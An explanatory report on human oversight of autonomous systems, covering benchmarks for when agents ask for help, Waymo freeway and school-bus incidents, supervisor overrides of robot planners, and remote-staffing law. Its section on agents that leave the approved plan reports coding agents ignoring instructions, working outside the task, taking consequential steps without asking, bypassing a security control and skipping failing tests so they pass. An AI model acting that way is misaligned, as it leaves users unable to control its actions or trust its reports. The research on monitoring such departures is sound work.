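*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests for gaps of this kind. Each of its programming and database tasks contains three to five "blockers", pieces of missing information that the agent discovers as it works and that each need a separate question. The benchmark measures precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real blocker, and recall, the share of blockers it asks about. Its Ask-F1 score combines the two, and the standard formula for an F1 score is

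*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).*

The table applies the formula to three invented agents on a task with four blockers.

| Agent | Questions | Blockers covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once, about a real gap | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Asks about everything | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

To score well, an agent must find the gaps without asking its user too many questions. Models from different developers failed in different ways, which again suggests that asking depends more on the model than on the task.

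### Rewards for guessing and for asking

The benchmark's creators argue that most tests of agents reward acting confidently without help. Suppose a test gives one point for a finished task and nothing otherwise, and an agent has a 40% chance of correctly guessing a piece of information it lacks. Guessing earns 0.4 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing if the test provides nobody to answer. Training an agent on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

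The agent's best policy depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct result earns one point. If someone can answer and each question loses the agent 0.1 points, asking earns 0.9, so the agent should guess only when it is more than 90% sure. If nobody can answer and a wrong result loses a point, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the agent does better to leave the task undone. Researchers have begun to test that choice separately, in *AgentAbstain* (2026). According to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, earlier benchmarks penalised wrong results in general, but none specifically penalised agents for being confidently wrong because they hadn't asked.

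When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for its Ask-F1 score, the model covered more of the blockers, asked a smaller proportion of irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Rewarding precision as well as recall is important because a reward for every question would produce the agent in the second row of the table.

This is good evidence that developers can train systems to ask for help. It is weaker evidence about systems that are confidently wrong in real work, because the reward depends on people having found and marked the gaps beforehand, and they can't mark gaps they haven't thought of. An agent may learn to ask about missing file names and conflicting instructions, yet remain just as confident that a folder of live data is an old backup.

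### The cost of asking too often

A question is worth asking when the mistake it could prevent costs more, on average, than the interruption. If the person always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

*chance of a mistake > cost of asking / cost of a mistake.*

If a question takes 2 minutes of a programmer's time and a mistake takes 30 minutes to repair, an agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 2/30, or about 7%. For a mistake that takes 50 hours to repair, the threshold falls to about 0.07%, so the agent should ask about almost every such action.

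People also give wrong answers, so their error rate has to be added to the right-hand side. If the programmer gets 5% of answers wrong, the limits rise to about 12% for the minor mistake and 5% for the serious one. Nearly all of the limit for the serious mistake comes from wrong answers, and the interruption hardly affects it. In that case, an organisation would gain more by giving the programmer time and information than by making the question quicker to answer.

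If one person supervises ten robots that each make 30 decisions an hour, and each request for help takes 20 seconds to answer, the toy-food robot's request rate of 58% would produce 174 requests an hour and take 58 minutes to handle. The uncalibrated method's rate of 72% would take 72 minutes, more than one person has in an hour. Queues become long well before a supervisor is busy for 58 minutes of every hour. To stay busy no more than 70% of the time, one person could supervise only about seven of the toy-food robots.

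Asking too often can also make the answers worse, as it did for Fong's volunteers and for users of coding agents. Conformal prediction assumes that every answer is correct, so halving the permitted error rate may give a worse result if the extra questions make the supervisor careless.

One compromise is to set different error rates for different actions, each with its own calibration cases. A drone could accept a 20% chance of error when choosing which bend to photograph next, but only 1% when deciding whether to abandon a possible victim. It would then ask for help more readily when a mistake matters more, though it could still be confidently wrong in either decision and not ask.

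### The freeway closure in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

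These were part of a series of closed-lane incidents. Waymo's recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

It is not known whether the three cars asked for help. Neither Potter nor Rivers mentions a request. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives Waymo's explanation only as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. That description fits a car that asked and got no answer in time, one that received bad advice, or one that never asked.

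The best clue is Waymo's account of similar incidents in the spring, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them in one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

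A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help. A car that detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else has the relevant information and weighs it wrongly. It may not request help either, if its software ranks the options with little uncertainty. So the spring incidents look like confident errors, and the November ones may well have been too. But the filing covers only the earlier ones and doesn't report whether those cars requested help.

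A request might also have come too late. At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres a second, or about 145 metres if an agent takes 5 seconds to answer. Waymo's summer update addressed this by making cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. Slowing down on a suspicion gives an agent time to help, and a needless slowdown usually does little harm, although slowing sharply on a freeway has risks.

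The same remedy let remote assistance do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June, so the autumn incidents happened after Waymo had improved both the cars' recognition and the help available to them. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the earlier restriction and corrective actions had not been enough.

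Another recall in November involved a Waymo car that may not have recognised that it needed help. The car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal reports that on 6 November Waymo finished updating its software to address the problem. If the car took the missing signal to mean that it could go, it had no uncertainty to report. A human driver would probably have remembered that the officer was still there.

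Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as seven did on one day in May. During the San Francisco power cut, shared uncertainty led cars to send too many requests for help at once. When cars are confident in the same mistake, they can all drive past the cones without sending a request. But staff who learn that one car has entered a closure can keep the rest of the fleet off that stretch without waiting for a request, and for planned roadworks they can do so before the first car arrives.

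Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is a sensible priority if the cars misjudged the closures with high confidence, because they wouldn't have requested help and more remote agents would have made no difference. Waymo could show whether this happened by publishing, for each of the 11 incidents, whether the car requested help and how far it was from the closure when it did.

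## What happens when the supervisor disagrees with the system's plan

A system doesn't request help when it assigns high confidence to its plan, so a supervisor who disagrees has to start the intervention. Suppose four drones are searching a river, and one leaves the bend where the supervisor expects to find the victim and heads for the far bank. The supervisor may have information the drone lacks, such as a sighting at the bend that a witness has just reported. Or the supervisor may want to check the most likely places twice, while the drones' plan is designed to cover as much water as possible. Or the supervisor may be wrong to object, because a drone with a better camera is already on its way to the bend and the supervisor hasn't noticed.

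An override probably improves the search in the first two cases. In the third, it sends two drones to the same bend and leaves the far bank unsearched. Whether overrides help overall depends on how often each case comes up and how much each override helps or hurts. If a supervisor overrides 12 bad plans and 8 good ones, saving 5 minutes on each bad plan and wasting 6 on each good one, the overrides save 12 minutes overall. If 10 of the plans were bad and 10 were good, the overrides would waste 10 minutes overall.

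### Ways to respond to a bad plan

The mildest response is to supply the missing information and let the system replan. This is what users of Claude Code most often do when they interrupt it. It works only if the software can accept the information, and many planners have no field for a report such as "a man on the bridge heard shouting".

A supervisor who wants a different kind of search can change the goal. This affects every drone, so a badly chosen goal does more damage than one bad order. Adjusting the plan is narrower because the supervisor keeps one drone at the bend and leaves the others alone. Taking over gives the supervisor the most control over that drone, but while flying it by hand, they can hardly supervise the other three.

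Stopping is the quickest response because the supervisor doesn't need a better plan first. A drone can hover for 20 seconds with little delay to its task while the supervisor checks where the others are going. If stopping is safe, a brief stop is a good choice for a supervisor who isn't sure why a plan looks wrong.

### When a person improves on the planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues measured how much a person's guidance adds to an automatic planner. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track the hostile ones and destroy them once the participant approved the shot.

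The planner divided the map into cells and gave each a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle looked at part of a cell and found nothing new, the planner lowered the probability:

*new probability = old probability × (1 − share of the cell observed).*

If a cell had a 20% chance of containing a target and a vehicle observed half of it, the chance fell to 10%. The probabilities also spread to neighbouring cells over time because the targets could move.

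A vehicle with time to spare chose the path most likely to reveal something new, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With three choices at each waypoint, there are 81 paths of four waypoints and 59,049 paths of ten. As a result, the vehicles could keep searching nearby cells and leave a promising area further away unsearched. A person looking at the whole map could see that area and create a search task there.

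The vehicles then divided the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bid the amount by which a task would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task. A new search task from the supervisor could change what several vehicles did, but the supervisor never had to choose which vehicle would do it.

When the planner had a better schedule, the supervisor could accept it, keep the current one or try a variation by dragging in a task that the planner had left out. The planner then recalculated and showed the result next to the other schedules, or removed the task if there wasn't enough time or fuel. The supervisor had to approve any new schedule, which is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, but the vehicles kept following the old schedule in the meantime.

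The researchers compared people who guided the planner with an operator who accepted every schedule and never added a search task.

| Measure | Effect of a person's guidance |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more when new schedules came every 30 or 45 seconds, but no clear difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
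| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

People helped decide where to look and when to revisit a place. They had no measurable effect on tracking, which requires fast calculations about several moving objects, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. But Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the automation could reduce the system's overall performance and increase their own workload.

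The 50% figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who followed the instruction to look at new schedules when prompted. They also performed better than the other 22, who mostly ignored the prompts or responded only some of the time. If the 22 had found no more targets than the planner did without guidance, the average gain across all 31 would be at most about 15%. The result shows how much a cooperative supervisor can add, but an organisation should not expect the same gain from every supervisor.

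The nine changed about 30% of the proposed schedules, so they weren't simply obedient. They tended to play more video games than the others, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles, so an organisation that recruits supervisors for their experience may also recruit people who disagree with the system on principle.

The experiment also dates from 2010 or earlier and ran on a Pentium 4 computer. A modern planner could look further ahead than four waypoints, which would probably reduce the supervisor's advantage from seeing the whole map. Looking further ahead wouldn't help with anything the designers left out of the planner's scoring, which is why Cummings and colleagues describe such planners as brittle.

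### How often to offer a new plan

The planner could produce a new schedule about every 10 seconds. Frequent replanning can overload operators, so Cummings and colleagues held the schedules back and prompted people every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times in a 10-minute session.

The nine participants searched less of the map and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. Their results at 45 and 120 seconds were about the same. Overload doesn't seem to explain this, because they were busy only 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance tends to fall. How busy they were also didn't differ clearly between intervals.

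Part of the explanation may be that the vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and each new schedule could assign them some. Even the operator who accepted every schedule covered more ground when new ones came less often. A plan that looks slightly better may therefore not be worth switching to, even if approving it takes the supervisor no time.

For actual use, the designers set the button to light up only when a new schedule scored at least 10% better than the current one. This seems more sensible than a timer, although the experiment didn't test it. Cummings and colleagues expect the best interval to change during a mission but leave open how to find it.

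### Five interventions in an hour underground

A supervisor of robots in a tunnel has less chance to disagree, because the robots are often out of radio contact. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Colorado team that came third in the final of a DARPA competition for underground search and rescue. One person supervised two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones as they looked for objects such as backpacks and phones. The team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres.

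The robots explored on their own and kept going when they lost contact. Whenever a robot was in range, the supervisor could see its destination and planned path, the minimum needed to disagree with its plan. The supervisor could then send it to a different point or drive it with a joystick.

In the 60-minute final run, the supervisor intervened five times, or once per 48 minutes of robot time. Biggie and colleagues call these interventions "strategic" and "low-level", which suggests the supervisor mostly took the joystick to drive a robot somewhere that mattered for the whole mission. The supervisor also checked the objects the robots reported and could correct an object's type or location before submitting it. These corrections don't seem to be counted among the five interventions, though they directly affected the score.

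A low number of interventions may mean that the robots' plans were good, that the supervisor could see only some of the plans, or that the supervisor objected to some but let them proceed. Counting interventions doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to record what the robot was about to do each time the supervisor intervened and, where a simulation allows it, to rerun the mission without the intervention.

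### Who prevails

Designers have to decide in advance whose choice counts when the person and the system disagree, because there is rarely time to argue.

| System | What the person can do | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The four vehicles in Cummings's experiment | Choose tasks and change or refuse schedules | The person on which tasks to do, if the planner can fit them in; the software on routes and on which vehicle does what |
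| The underground robots | Send a robot to a point or drive it | The person, while the robot is in contact |
| Driverless vehicles from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox | Answer questions, approve plans or suggest paths | The vehicle |
| Tesla's driverless taxis | Change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | The person, within limits, but the car must first grant access for remote driving |
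| The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system | Fly the aircraft and override an automatic recovery | The pilot, even after the software takes over to avoid a crash |

The driverless-vehicle companies explained their rules in replies to Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional wrote that its agents can approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area, but the car won't proceed if it detects an object in its path. Nuro wrote that its software overrides human input that could create a safety risk. Markey's office reports that every company gave such an assurance, but Tesla's published letter doesn't contain one.

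Letting the vehicle overrule the agent makes sense for avoiding collisions, because the vehicle has a current view and the agent's is slightly delayed. It makes less sense for judgements about the wider situation, such as whether to keep out of a street where police are dealing with a shooting. A better rule might be that the vehicle stops whenever either the agent or its own software determines that it should. This rule would need exceptions for places where stopping is dangerous, such as a railway crossing, and it would produce more stationary cars.

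### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next.

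Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, a fourth car went past. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

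The car's first decision was correct, but the human agent's wrong answer replaced it. A more cautious car would have been safer without the agent. Five other drivers also passed the bus, without asking anyone.

Waymo gave Markey its assurance about unsafe advice five weeks later. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on such assurances. It does show that they don't cover every kind of bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but this kind of check is weakest where the system needs help. This car requested help with the bus's signals, presumably because its software couldn't interpret them reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

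The incident doesn't show that the car would have ignored a child in the road. Waymo says the sensors and software that detect people kept working as its cars drove past school buses in an earlier series of incidents. But the law requires drivers to wait so that a child's safety doesn't depend on each driver seeing the child in time.

The agent may have misread the image or the question, or clicked the wrong button. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. A delay of a fraction of a second probably can't explain the error, since the signals were still active when the car drove off. Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines can't explain it either, because this agent was in Michigan.

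The car could have treated "No" as evidence instead of a decision. Suppose its software puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and agents get such questions wrong 5% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

*(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 11%.*

That error rate is far too high to justify driving past a bus full of children to save a minute. A second "No" from another agent would reduce it to about 0.6% if the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, but they might not be, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures. A "Yes" needs no second opinion, since the worst result of a wrong one is a short wait.

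Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of a software fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed the cars to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking buses. Both rules were reasonable, but after an update in the autumn of 2025 the software sometimes gave the second priority, so a car that had stopped for a school bus calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo changed the priority and had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident in January.

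So a car could pass a stopped bus because its own plan was bad or because a person had led it to abandon a good one. More human control might have prevented the first error but would have made the second more likely. Most of the incidents came after the 2025 update, so in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin schools had recorded 19 violations and the Atlanta schools six.

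Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

### Whether showing reasons helps

A supervisor can't tell a bad plan from a good but surprising one without knowing the system's reasons for it. But showing the reasons may lead people to accept more plans of both kinds. The table gives three invented results for a supervisor who reviews 100 plans, 80 good and 20 bad.

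| What the supervisor sees | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| The plan with a persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 79 |
| The plan with reasons the supervisor can check | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanation, the supervisor makes 79 correct decisions instead of 70, but also lets through 17 bad plans instead of 10. Measuring only overall accuracy, or only how much people trust the system, would not reveal the increase in bad plans let through. Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned display raises a similar concern because it increased misplaced confidence.

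A system's reason for its plan is useful if the supervisor can compare it with something they already know. Given the reason "I am searching upstream because the victim fell in at the mill", a supervisor who knows that the victim fell in at the bridge can reject the plan at once. "This route maximises the chance of detection" sounds better, but the supervisor has nothing to check it against.

Explaining a group's decision is harder, because no single machine may hold all the information behind it. In the auction that Cummings and colleagues used, vehicles exchanged bids for tasks, and none needed the reasons behind another's bid. "Drone 3 is searching the north bank because it bid highest" would be true but almost useless to a supervisor who wanted drone 2 there. The supervisor needs to know what would happen if drone 2 went, for instance that it would run low on fuel and have to abandon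 a target. Trying out a different schedule shows this. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which this sort of back-and-forth improved performance and situation awareness.

### Agents that leave the approved plan

People who use software agents can often read the plan before work starts, but the agent may not follow it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't want or expect. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 such failures, which they sorted into 23 types.

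Several types are disagreements about the plan or about who may change it:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Made a plan the user didn't expect, such as an overcomplicated one | 1.8% |
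| Asked for permission it didn't need | 1.2% |

Users rarely complained about the plan itself. Complaints that the agent had gone off course were about six times as common. The researchers paraphrased one user as saying that they approve the plan and then the agent "quietly does something else".

These shares don't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them and most of the posts came from programmers. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026, the types of failure users had met most often didn't match the most common ones on Reddit. Unprompted memory was also a poor guide to how often agents fail. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure when first asked, but they recognised many more after reading examples.

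The same users rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the most serious types, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential step without asking, would be the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't measure what users actually catch. If they are right, users will mostly notice, and be able to object to, the less serious types.

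Most of these disagreements come after the work is done. One participant reviewed all of an agent's changes, discarded them and made the small fix by hand. That participant now sets each task's limits in advance and reads the changes instead of the agent's summary. Another tells the agent not to write code until the two of them have agreed on what to build, and limits its time and number of attempts. Both rated the failure as minor and said they would delegate again, despite the wasted work.

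Mittal and colleagues recommend three features, which they haven't tested. Before a task starts, users could preview all of it as a "dry run". During the work, the display could group the agent's actions under the user's goals, so that any action serving none of them stands out. Afterwards, users could check what happened from screenshots or a short replay, without relying on the agent's own account.

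Software could also compare the agent's actions with the approved plan. Process mining, the study of how organisations carry out their procedures, already uses a similar technique called conformance checking. If the plan was to edit three files and the agent opens a fourth, a monitor could pause the agent and prompt the user. The user could then object before the work is finished, even if the agent didn't recognise that it had departed from the plan.

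A monitor that detects when an agent leaves its plan wouldn't catch an agent that follows the plan but defeats its purpose. For example, when one user asked for failing tests to pass, the agent marked them to be skipped. The monitor could also stop an agent that has a good reason to change course, and users in the study complained about agents that stuck to a plan after events had made it useless. When the monitor detects a departure, the user still has to decide whether the plan or the agent was right.

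## Whether law should fix staffing ratios and response times

Companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States largely decide for themselves how many remote workers to put on duty and how long a vehicle may wait for an answer. If a company cuts staff too far, outsiders may not notice until its cars start blocking streets. A law could set a minimum, such as one worker for every five cars. An inspector could check this by counting the workers on shift and the cars on the road, without trusting the company's account of how well its software drives.

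Opponents argue that no single ratio suits every company. Suppose two companies each run 300 cars. At the first, each car requests help every 30 minutes and an answer takes 30 seconds. Five agents are busy on average, so a staff of seven would be busy about 70% of the time. At the second, each car requests help every 5 minutes and an answer takes a minute, which keeps an average of 60 agents busy. A rule requiring one agent for every five cars would make both companies have 60 agents on duty. That is more than eight times what the first company needs, and it leaves the second with no spare capacity.

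The right ratio also depends on where a system operates and what safe fallback it has. A car that can pull into a parking bay can wait longer for help than one that has stopped on a railway crossing. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objects that a fixed ratio isn't tied to measures of performance such as requests for help per hour, trip or mile. The objection is good, but outsiders can't use those measures while the companies keep them secret.

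### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to Markey's office. All except Aurora and Tesla gave figures for network delay. A dash in the table means that the senator's report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
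|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

No federal standard says how much delay is acceptable, and Markey's office found no research that identifies when delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure it cites comes from research on remote driving. Several companies replied that if a vehicle can't get an answer in time, it will use its safe fallback, usually pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without the help it requested. The Waymo car that stopped sideways in front of an ambulance in Austin suggests the objection is sound.

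A legal limit on network delay would still leave most of the wait unregulated, because it takes much longer to find an available agent and for that agent to look at the scene. A more useful limit would cover the time from when the car sends its request to when it receives the answer.

Markey also wants rules on where agents work and what licence they hold. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas, and they need a driving licence from the country where they work, not an American one. In February, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Markey's office. It is reasonable to require agents to know the traffic law where the cars drive, but requiring them to work in the United States wouldn't have prevented the school-bus error in Austin, because that agent was in Michigan.

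### What Congress and the regulator have done since

On 31 March, Markey published his findings and asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate. In his letter to NHTSA, he accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also promised a bill covering delay, location, qualifications and reporting, but did not list a staffing ratio among its subjects (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

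NHTSA's most relevant step has been to start updating its guidance on driverless vehicles for the first time since 2017. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the update will cover remote assistance, but guidance doesn't bind companies. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing driverless vehicles.

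Binding rules may follow. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* cites a warning from the safety group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety that the consortium's work should not replace federal requirements.

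Congress had done less by the summer. The transport package that a House committee passed in the spring did not include the SELF DRIVE Act, which would stop states and cities from banning driverless passenger vehicles. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how these vehicles deal with emergency services. The Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass a general law on driverless passenger vehicles that session.

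### How California dropped its ratio

California came closest to setting a staffing ratio and response time in law. Senate Bill 1246, which State Senator Dave Cortese wrote and the union SEIU sponsored, originally required one remote worker for every three driverless taxis and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes of a crash or a call from emergency services. The companies replied that a technician might need more than an hour to reach a car on some highways, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). A revised version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, allowed five taxis per worker and required the technician to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time.

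The main evidence for a ratio of one person to five vehicles came from a study by Bogg and Birrell, which the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) summarises. People monitoring automated vehicles were most aware of the situation and made the best decisions when they had five. They could handle up to nine for a short time before their performance fell significantly. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistook normal driving for a problem and took control from the software unnecessarily. On this evidence, the bill's original ratio would have made supervision worse.

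But the study examined only the task of watching vehicles, while Waymo's agents only respond to requests from the cars. A ratio of one person for every five cars would have required 600 people on duty for Waymo's fleet of 3,000 in February, instead of about 70. If cars sent requests at the rate assumed in the earlier calculation, those 600 would be busy only 8% of the time. A legislator might still want 600 people, but the law would then have to require them to watch the cars.

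In June the committee recommended removing the ratio. It argued that the software would keep improving, that a $5,000 penalty was too heavy for a new industry, and that the same research suggested people could safely supervise more than five vehicles. The last argument is weak because the study supports only seven vehicles, or nine in a surge, far fewer than Waymo's 43 per agent. A stronger argument would have been that the study measured a different job.

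By July the bill instead required enough staff to "immediately respond" to all calls and incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at one time. The summary includes no ratio. The capacity requirement is useful, but a network that can carry 300 sessions doesn't help much if only 70 people are there to answer.

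The law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The summary includes no such requirement for assistants who only give advice, so Waymo can apparently keep its agents in the Philippines. Companies must send technicians immediately after a crash or an official request, and the DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times.

*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, lists penalties for a vehicle that obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. His office cites a car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025 that took a highway patrol officer about 30 minutes to get into and move. A 30-minute limit is lenient when the vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

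Both sides had money at stake, but that doesn't show what the right number of staff is. SEIU argued that remote jobs should be in the United States because driverless cars replace American drivers, while the companies would have had to pay for the extra staff.

### Thirty seconds to answer the phone

California already has one fixed response time. Since 1 July 2026, autonomous vehicle companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The limit applies to calls made on a dedicated phone line or through a device in the car. During the earlier San Francisco power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

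The rule is easy to check, and it lets people at the scene start an intervention. But it doesn't limit how long a car waits after sending its own request, so a company could comply by moving agents to the phones while the cars' queue gets longer.

New reports to the DMV may not show that queue either. Regulations the DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to report "immobilizations", including how many minutes the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several vehicles stopped at once. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), an immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A car that waits six minutes for advice and then drives itself away doesn't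 meet that definition. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and many of those stops might not count as immobilizations.

The April regulations make it easier to enforce a response time. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. It can now reduce the number of vehicles, restrict the area, road types or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. The freeway ban on Waymo in November was a restriction by road type. A regulator that finds long waits can therefore cut the fleet until the existing staff can handle it, which raises the ratio of staff to vehicles even if the law doesn't set one.

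### Ratios and named supervisors elsewhere

The 2023 trial guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. California initially considered the same ratio. The rule limits how many vehicles a company can assign to each officer, but a company whose cars improve still needs the same number of officers per vehicle until the ministry changes the rule.

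Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off its autonomous driving and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without the supervisor. The law makes clear who has to act, which a staffing ratio doesn't, but it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so an overloaded supervisor can still formally meet its requirements.

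The strictest ratio is one to one. The US aviation regulator's 2016 rules for small drones prohibit a person from flying more than one at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver. With a waiver, one person can direct hundreds of drones in a light show. Waivers let the regulator examine a particular system and site before it allows a higher number, but every operator who wants to fly more than one drone has to apply. In August 2025, the regulator proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, in which people would oversee largely automated drones.

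### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates what a supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
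- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

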